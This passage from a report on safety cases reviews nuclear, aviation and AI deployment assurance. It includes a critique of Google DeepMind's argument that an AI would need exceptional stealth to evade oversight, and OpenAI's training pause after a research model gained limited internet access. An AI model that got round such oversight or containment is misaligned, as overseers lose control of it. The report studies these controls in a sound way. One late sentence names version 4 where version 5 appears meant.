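It might have done so by using ONR's distinction. One of the company's own defeaters is that it had very few human results to compare with the model's, and those results varied a lot. The developer could fix this before deployment by testing more people. Another defeater is that economic pressure might lead a developer to oversee AI less strictly than it oversees its employees. That depends on how staff use the model later, so no test before deployment can settle it. The reviewers suggest limiting the claim to a particular setting with particular oversight, and treating the case as inapplicable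 if that oversight is missing.

Such a limit needs a clear description of the setting, but the published case refers only to "internal deployment". The reviewers could not tell whether this meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search.

They also found weaknesses that were not on the company's list. The argument assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers respond with two accidents in which ordinary controls let harmful changes through without anyone having to hide anything. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed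 8.5 million Windows computers.

Like Aurora's percentage, a count of tests can give the wrong impression. The company reported 11 tests of situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. Nine were variations on one task, in which the model has to realise that it must change a configuration file. The reviewers put the number of distinct tests at about three.

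The review took fairly little work. Six people spent about one day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in total. The reviewers could see at the first reading that the case was incomplete, and they note that with closer contact they might have rejected it early and asked for the missing information. ONR does something similar with a formal readiness review before each new step.

The reviewers held the argument to the standard for a deployment decision. If the company meant it only as research, its main fault is how the company labelled it. The reviewers recommend that developers say whether they are publishing research or a deployment case. They also want the organisation to be the author of a deployment case, because it takes responsibility for the release and individual employees may find criticism of their work uncomfortable.

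### OpenAI's reviews before release

OpenAI has begun to require a review at each point where more people gain access to a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires one before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. As with ONR's series of gates, passing one review does not give permission for everything that follows.

OpenAI also wants checks during training, when a model may already be able to cause trouble. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was then still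 working on a framework to codify the practice.

OpenAI published the proposal while it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October 2026 and began because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In this case, an open question about containment stopped work that was already under way. Under the new limits OpenAI set when it resumed, frontier training runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Like the hospital's five-day reading limit, these limits do not depend on the safety case being right.

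OpenAI makes the final decision itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI cannot deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it requires such safeguards during development too. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so some of these details may change.

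The word "sufficiently" leaves much to judgement, as do EASA's "sufficient mitigation" and ONR's "credible" plans. Unlike EASA and ONR, OpenAI's leaders judge their own products, and they do so while competitors release new models every few months.

### Comparing the schemes

| Case | What blocks the decision | What may stay open | Who is responsible for it | Limits in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
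| Reactor designs | Unacceptable shortfalls; GDA issues also block full confirmation | Assessment findings | The future licensee | No safety-related construction without separate permission |
| Aircraft electronics | Significant problems without enough mitigation or justification | Other known problems, with reasons | Companies at equipment, system and aircraft level | Limits on functions or operation |
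| Nimrod | Nothing, in practice | Open and unclassified hazards | The ministry's project team | The aircraft kept flying |
| Aurora | Any open claim about the launch route | Claims about other routes and conditions | Aurora | One route, at first by day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro argument | Unclear | Defeaters that the company listed | Google DeepMind | "Internal deployment", without details |
| OpenAI | A failed review before staff use or release | Whatever the company's leaders judge acceptable | OpenAI | Containment, monitoring and the power to halt |

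Both regulators expect a named record for each open item and a reason for leaving it open, and they limit what anyone may do while it remains open. They also require companies to tell whoever inherits an item, which matters because that company may have had no part in the original decision.

To decide whether an open item is acceptable, ONR asks mainly whether the evidence could exist yet, while EASA asks how much harm the problem could do. Neither question is enough for the hospital. The winter results cannot exist before winter, but that doesn't make it safe to use an untested tool then. The dataset licensor's missing records about its specialists can never be recovered, but their absence may do little harm now that the hospital's own staff are regrading the letters. An author should answer both questions for each item and record the answers separately.

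The developers' schemes differ from the regulators' mainly in who can refuse to let work go ahead with items open. A vendor cannot turn a GDA issue into a finding without ONR's agreement. By contrast, Aurora could have changed its weights or its list of claims, and OpenAI's leaders can reject their advisers' recommendations. An outside reviewer helps only if it has enough information and actually does the review. Formal independence was not enough in the case of QinetiQ, or of the assessor on the Cambrian line, who accepted a review from another project.

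### Whether the schemes work

There is no good evidence that any of these schemes prevents accidents. ONR has completed assessments of four designs, but no reactor of those designs has yet operated in Britain, so there is no operating record. Civil aviation has an excellent safety record, but most of it predates EASA's guidance, and many other practices contributed to it. EASA wrote the guidance because earlier advice was inconsistent and incomplete, which is a good reason but doesn't show that the guidance has made flying safer.

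The Nimrod accident is strong evidence that people can misread an unfinished safety case as a finished one, with fatal results, but it is weaker evidence for any particular remedy. The duct hazard was eventually classified and an independent adviser supported the case, so the case would have passed a scheme that required only those two things.

The review of Google DeepMind's argument shows that outsiders can find important gaps in a few months of part-time work. The reviewers did not know how the company decided to deploy, so their findings cannot establish whether closing those gaps would have changed the decision.

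Researchers could get better evidence from existing records. ONR gives every assessment finding its own identifier, and aircraft companies do the same for problem reports. Researchers could take a few hundred old items and count how many the next company closed as planned, how many led to a design change, and how many later contributed to an incident. If "Functional" problems caused serious incidents nearly as often as "Significant" ones, the classes would be a poor guide to safety risk. The hospital can start small by recording what it expects to happen with each item it accepts and checking a year later.

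## Keeping a verdict valid when a dependency changes

A year is too long to wait before checking some of the hospital's items, because the model behind the tool may change next month. Each verdict applies only to a particular tool in a particular use, and it lapses when either changes, when its time limit passes, or when new information contradicts it.

| Trigger | When the verdict stops applying | Hospital example |
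|---|---|---|
| New version | When the new version starts handling real work | The supplier replaces version 4 of the hosted model |
| Supplier's notice | On the date in the notice, or at once if it reveals an existing fault | The lookup operator reports that some drug pairs have been missing for weeks |
| Incident | At once, for any claim that the incident may contradict | A clinician finds a probable cancer at the bottom of the queue |
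| Changed use | When the new use begins | A new clinic sends letters written by midwives |
| Expired deadline | On the deadline, without anyone having to decide | October ends, and the hospital has no winter results |
| Failed assumption | When someone finds the failure, though the claim may have been wrong for longer | The daily checks find an eleventh missing drug pair in a year |

A safety case can lose an assumption when people's behavior changes, even if the equipment stays the same. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, give the example of a train's warning buzzer. The safety case may assume that drivers respond to the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking. Similarly, the hospital's clinicians could come to trust the tool and start skimming the letters it ranks low.

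### From a change to a revised verdict

The hospital can handle all these triggers with one procedure.

1. Somebody detects the change and records what changed, when, and how they know.
2. The author finds every claim that relies on the dependency, either directly or through other evidence.
3. The author downgrades those claims to unsupported or false.
4. Whoever is responsible for the system decides whether it may keep running normally, run with limits, switch to a fallback mode or stop.
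5. The team gathers new evidence or changes the system.
6. The committee restores the verdict, replaces it with a narrower or conditional one, or withdraws it.

Kelly and McDermid's process covers most of this. Its "damage" phase traces what a change affects, and its "recovery" phase repairs the argument. The process deals with the document, so an operator has to add the fourth step, a decision that can't wait for the repair because patients' letters arrive every day.

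The second step is easier if each item of evidence has a list of everything that went into it, with version numbers. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat call this an input manifest in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*. A program can search the manifests for old versions, and can follow indirect dependencies if the inputs have manifests too. The hospital's test on 400 letters, for example, would list both the hosted model and the second model that marked the answers, so a change to either would flag the test.

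The author then follows the links in the argument. Kelly and McDermid treat a changed claim as a challenge to the claims above it, the support below it and its context. A changed context item also challenges every claim that inherits it. If the hospital had attached "Hosted model, version 4" to its top claim, a new version would challenge the entire case.

These rules are deliberately pessimistic, and an engineer decides which flagged items the change really affects. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason whenever the engineer finds no impact. Without that record, a later reader can't tell whether anyone checked the claim.

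In Kelly and McDermid's worked example, a nuclear reactor's shutdown system has to respond within five seconds. An analysis of the program gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and tests separately supported the five-second claim. The engineers then learn that the analysis tool had a flaw. They could rely on the tests alone for a while, which would make the argument weaker, but Kelly and McDermid suggest repeating the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would have to revise the 2.7-second claim, but the five-second claim would still hold because 2.9 seconds is within the limit.

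Software does only part of this work. *Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviews 26 approaches published between 2000 and 2020. Most flagged more items than the change had affected, and 15 found only the items it affected directly. None addressed a changed assumption about the operating context, so an engineer had to check by hand everything that depended on that assumption. This is a serious gap for a case built on outside services, since many of its assumptions concern how other people behave.

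### How far a failure rate can move

A margin is more useful if the author knows its size before anything changes. In *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat calculate the margin from a fault tree. They work out how much each component's failure probability can rise before the whole system misses its target, then record that limit in a contract attached to the claim it protects.

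They demonstrate the method on a hypothetical aircraft braking system. Its control unit has two channels that can each turn the pilot's pedal movements into braking commands, and a switch that selects which channel to use. A validity monitor reports whether the unit is working. The probability that a fault in the unit causes a loss of braking commands must stay below 3.30 × 10⁻⁵ per flight.

The fault tree shows which failures are enough to cause that loss:

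- the validity monitor wrongly reports a failure
- the switch sticks between positions
- both channels fail
- the switch sticks on a channel that fails

A channel fails if its electronics or its power supply fails, with a combined probability of 1.50 × 10⁻⁴ + 6.75 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.175 × 10⁻⁴. The switch sticks on a given channel with probability 1.30 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the four routes gives

$$8.00\times10^{-7} + 6.50\times10^{-7} + (2.175\times10^{-4})^2 + 2(1.30\times10^{-5})(2.175\times10^{-4}) \approx 1.50\times10^{-6}$$

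The system therefore has a margin of 3.30 × 10⁻⁵ − 1.50 × 10⁻⁶, or 3.15 × 10⁻⁵. If a failure can cause harm by itself, any increase in its probability reduces the margin by the same amount. A channel failure causes harm only in combination with another rare failure, so its probability can rise much further before the margin is used up. For the switch sticking on one channel, the limit is 3.15 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 2.175 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.1448.

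| Failure | Current probability | Largest allowed increase | Increase ÷ current probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity monitor wrongly reports a failure | 8.00 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 39 |
| Switch sticks between positions | 6.50 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 48 |
| Electronics fail in one channel | 1.50 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1448 | 965 |
| Power supply fails in one channel | 6.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1448 | 2,145 |
| Switch sticks on one channel | 1.30 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1448 | About 11,100 |

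The validity monitor has the smallest ratio, so it is the most sensitive part. A new monitor could fail ten times as often as the old one without breaking the contract, and the engineers would only have to update the figure. If it failed fifty times as often, the contract would break and they would have to revisit the claims attached to it.

The published example contains three errors. It gives the last ratio as 51,182, which doesn't follow from its figures, although the ranking stays the same. The limit of 0.1448 for the electronics and power supplies leaves out the case in which the switch sticks on the failed channel, and including it lowers the limit to about 0.137. The contract for the validity monitor allows the probability to increase by 3.2304 × 10⁻⁵, but that figure is the maximum for the probability itself, and an increase of that size would bring the total to 3.38 × 10⁻⁵, above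 the target. The last two errors are small, but both are on the unsafe side. An author can catch such errors by putting each limit back into the fault tree and recalculating the total.

Each contract also assumes that only one failure becomes more likely. If the failure probabilities of the validity monitor and the switch both rose to their allowed maximums, the total would be 6.45 × 10⁻⁵, nearly twice the target. Jaradat and Bate describe an extension that divides the margin among several failures in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*. They acknowledge that the method is less useful for software, whose failure probabilities are hard to estimate.

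The hospital can't build such a fault tree for a language model, but it can calculate a margin from its tests. Suppose the specialists finish regrading by 30 June and find six more urgent letters, all of which the tool had ranked low. The tool would then have ranked 96 of 108 urgent letters high enough, or 89%, and the 85% claim would no longer need its condition. A new version of the model could miss four more urgent letters and the claim would still hold, since 92 of 108 is 85%.

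### Updating the case during operation

The hospital's argument about version 4 could be entirely correct and still need replacing when the supplier changes the service. Engineers have traditionally expected a safety argument to change rarely. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the reasoning that if operation forces a change to the argument, the argument was invalid from the start. That is too strict for a service whose supplier keeps changing it.

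Denney, Pai and Habli proposed an alternative in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). The operator identifies the sources of uncertainty in the case, monitors them in service, uses the data to update confidence in the claims, and responds when a result crosses a threshold.

A **safety performance indicator** is a measurement with a threshold that is tied to a claim. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) notes that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires such indicators to gather possible violations of safety claims. The hospital could use these:

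| Indicator | Claim it concerns | Earliest useful warning |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the same fifty letters, sent every morning | Ranking | The next morning, for a broad change |
| Share of letters in which the model finds no medicines | Medicines | Within days |
| Working days between a letter's arrival and its reading | Review | Within a week |
| Letters that clinicians move up the queue | Ranking | When clinicians reach the misplaced letters |
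| Serious diagnoses among patients ranked low | Top claim | Months later |

The operator then has to turn these measurements into confidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses a logic that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. In the usual form of subjective logic, r favourable and s unfavourable observations give

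$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \quad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \quad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Eight good results and no bad ones give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With 98 good results and no bad ones, the uncertainty falls to 0.02. The hospital should restart the count when a new version arrives, because good results from version 4 would otherwise hide early failures of version 5.

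**Failure-rate contracts** can also serve as monitors. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, apply them to driverless factory vehicles that must detect people and other obstacles. The design assumes that a vehicle's control system fails dangerously 4 × 10⁻¹³ times per hour, and the contract breaks if the observed rate reaches 3.41 × 10⁻¹². (The example compares a probability over a year with a target that the standard sets per hour, so its numbers only illustrate the method.)

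Nobody could measure a rate that low. If 1,000 vehicles ran continuously for ten years and one control system failed, the observed rate would be more than 3,000 times the contract's limit. If none failed, the upper bound from the 3/n rule would still be about 10,000 times the limit. In practice, the monitor is useful for flagging the first failure, but a lack of failures is almost no evidence that the design figure was right.

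**Conditional safety certificates** let a system switch between guarantees that experts approved in advance. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) gives the example of an implement manufacturer that doesn't know the safety properties of the functions its product will rely on. The manufacturer can't promise one fixed level of safety, but its certificate can offer several guarantees, each with its own demands on the other equipment. *WAP* (2021), a paper on digital dependability identities, explains that the certificate has to be machine-readable so that the connected systems can check at run time which demands they meet. A guarantee can also be conditional on any run-time check with a yes-or-no answer.

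A certificate for the hospital's tool might have three levels.

| Conditions that the tool checks | What the hospital may rely on |
|---|---|
| The supplier reports the tested version, the fifty daily letters get their usual scores, and the lookup returns the test pair | The verified ranking claim |
| The supplier reports an unfamiliar version, but the other two checks pass | No ranking claim; the tool still sorts the queue, and clinicians read every letter within five working days |
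| Either of the other two checks fails | No ranking claim; letters go to clinicians unranked |

The tool can check a version name, but it can't reliably determine whether today's letters resemble the ones we tested. A certificate also doesn't help in situations its writers did not foresee.

These methods differ in how much they let software do. In *ACCESS* (2024), a method for engineering safety-critical systems, the automatic evaluation reports whether the assurance case is still valid but must not take control of the system. The hospital could let software switch to the fallback mode automatically, since a false alarm takes up only some of the clinicians' time, but a person should decide when to switch back.

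The evidence for these methods comes mostly from demonstrations. The braking system is hypothetical, the factory vehicles are an illustration, and Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use an example of aircraft that taxi by themselves. Cârlan and colleagues found that dynamic safety cases lacked both tool support and a worked example. Tools have improved since that review, but *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, on robots that work beside people, still describes practical applications as scarce. There are sensible engineering reasons for monitoring, but no measurements of how many accidents it prevents.

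### Late warnings and repeated tests

Some indicators reveal a problem only after the harm has begun. Suppose the hospital receives 40 urgent letters a week, and an unannounced change doubles the tool's miss rate from 11% to 22%. Clinicians will find about nine misplaced letters from the first week instead of four or five. By the time somebody decides this isn't chance, about nine more may be misplaced. The five-day reading limit protects those patients better than a more sensitive statistic would.

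More frequent checks give earlier warnings but more false alarms. If a daily check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Staff who investigate several false alarms a month may begin to ignore them.

Full tests also take up the specialists' time. The ranking tests take three weeks, so a new model version every two months would keep the hospital testing for more than a third of the year. The hospital can instead send the fifty daily letters after any sign of a server update, and run the full tests only for a new version or an unexplained shift in scores, but this will miss some small changes.

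The hospital must also not repeat a failed test until it passes. A version that should fail but has a 10% chance of passing each attempt has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The hospital should therefore set the number of attempts beforehand and count every result.

### Contract terms, fixed versions and fallback modes

| Measure | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
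| Contract terms | Give the hospital notice, permission to test, and access to the new version before the old one ends | Reveal a fault that the supplier hasn't noticed, or show that the new version is good enough |
| Fixed version | Keep test results relevant for longer and let the hospital choose when to switch | Prove which configuration is running, cover separate filters, or outlast the supplier's support |
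| Fallback mode | Limit harm while a claim has no support | Start if nobody detects the change, or work without enough staff |

The length of a notice period matters less than what the hospital can do during it. Sixty days' notice is little use if the hospital can't get the new version until day 59. The contract should guarantee a period in which both the old and new versions run, long enough for a full test, a repair and a second test.

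Keeping a dependency at one version also keeps that version's faults. If the supplier finds that version 4 misreads a common abbreviation and corrects this only in version 5, staying with version 4 may be more dangerous than upgrading, even though the hospital has tested version 4 and knows more about it.

Fallback modes need a time limit. Suppose 80 letters arrive each working day and clinicians can read only 70 when the letters are unranked. The backlog grows by ten a day, and after 35 working days it reaches 350 letters, or five days' reading. The hospital could keep to its five-day limit for about seven weeks if it started without a backlog and no clinicians fell ill.

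### The supplier retires version 4

On 1 August the supplier announces that it will withdraw version 4 on 30 September and recommends version 5, which it released in June. The hospital's verdicts still hold on 2 August because version 4 is still in service. The committee sets every verdict that relies on version 4 to expire on 30 September, or on the day the tool switches if that comes first.

The author searches the evidence lists for the model and finds four affected claims.

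| Claim | Why the change matters | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | All the test results are for version 4 | The same letters, scored by both versions |
| Measurement | Version 5 may have seen the test letters during training | Newly graded letters, written after its release |
| Medicines | The model picks out the drug names | The test on 400 letters, with pharmacists checking a sample of the passes |
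| Outage | Version 5 may report failures differently | Repeated tests with missing, late and garbled scores |
| Review | No impact, because clinicians read the letter itself | None, but the author records the reason |

The committee lets version 4 continue as before. Staff connect version 5 to a copy of the tool that doesn't affect the real queue, and use most of August for the tests. They also run any tests on version 4 that they might need for open complaints.

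The medicines test fails on the first day. Version 5 returns "warfarin 3 mg" where version 4 returned "warfarin", and the lookup doesn't recognise the longer name. The lookup's reply still includes the known pair that the tool adds to every query, so the outage guard doesn't trigger. The pharmacists' own list would have caught only the most dangerous combinations. Staff change the tool to remove doses before each query, and the full test then passes.

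The ranking results look acceptable until the author separates them by length.

| Urgent letters in the dataset | Version 4 ranked high enough | Version 5 ranked high enough |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two pages | 81 of 90 | 84 of 90 |
| Longer than two pages | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| All | 96 of 108 (89%) | 93 of 108 (86%) |

Version 5 misses only three more urgent letters overall than the previous version, which is within the margin of four. A committee that saw only the total would keep the 85% claim and put version 5 into service, even though it might miss half of the long urgent letters. The hospital therefore decides to send letters longer than two pages to clinicians without ranking them.

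It chose that rule after seeing the results, so it needs a test on letters it didn't use to make the choice. The specialists grade 200 shorter letters from July and August and find 20 urgent ones, all of which version 5 ranked high. Under the formula for clean tests, this supports a miss rate of at most about 14%, just enough for the 85% claim. The result also makes it less likely that version 5 did well on the dataset only because it had seen those letters before.

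One item is still open when the committee meets on 15 September. The supplier's 96% figure applies to version 4, and its test results for version 5 won't be ready until late October. That test includes 800 urgent letters, so it could reveal a weakness that a test of only 20 would miss. The committee sets a pass mark before seeing the results and allows the switch with a limit.

> **This claim is conditionally verified until 31 October.** With version 5 of the hosted model, the tool ranks at least 85% of the urgent letters in the licensed dataset high enough. This applies to typed letters of up to two pages about adults, and depends on the supplier's test finding at least 90% of the letters that need a specialist within two weeks. The head of outpatient referrals is responsible for obtaining the test result. Until it arrives, clinicians read every letter within five working days. If it has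 not arrived by 31 October, this verdict lapses and letters go to clinicians unranked.

The tool switches to version 4 on 16 September. For the two weeks before that, version 4 scores the same letters in the background. If the two versions rank a letter more than a few places apart, a clinician reads it that day. The work takes 45 days, so with only 30 days' notice the hospital would have to choose between an untested model and two weeks of unranked letters.
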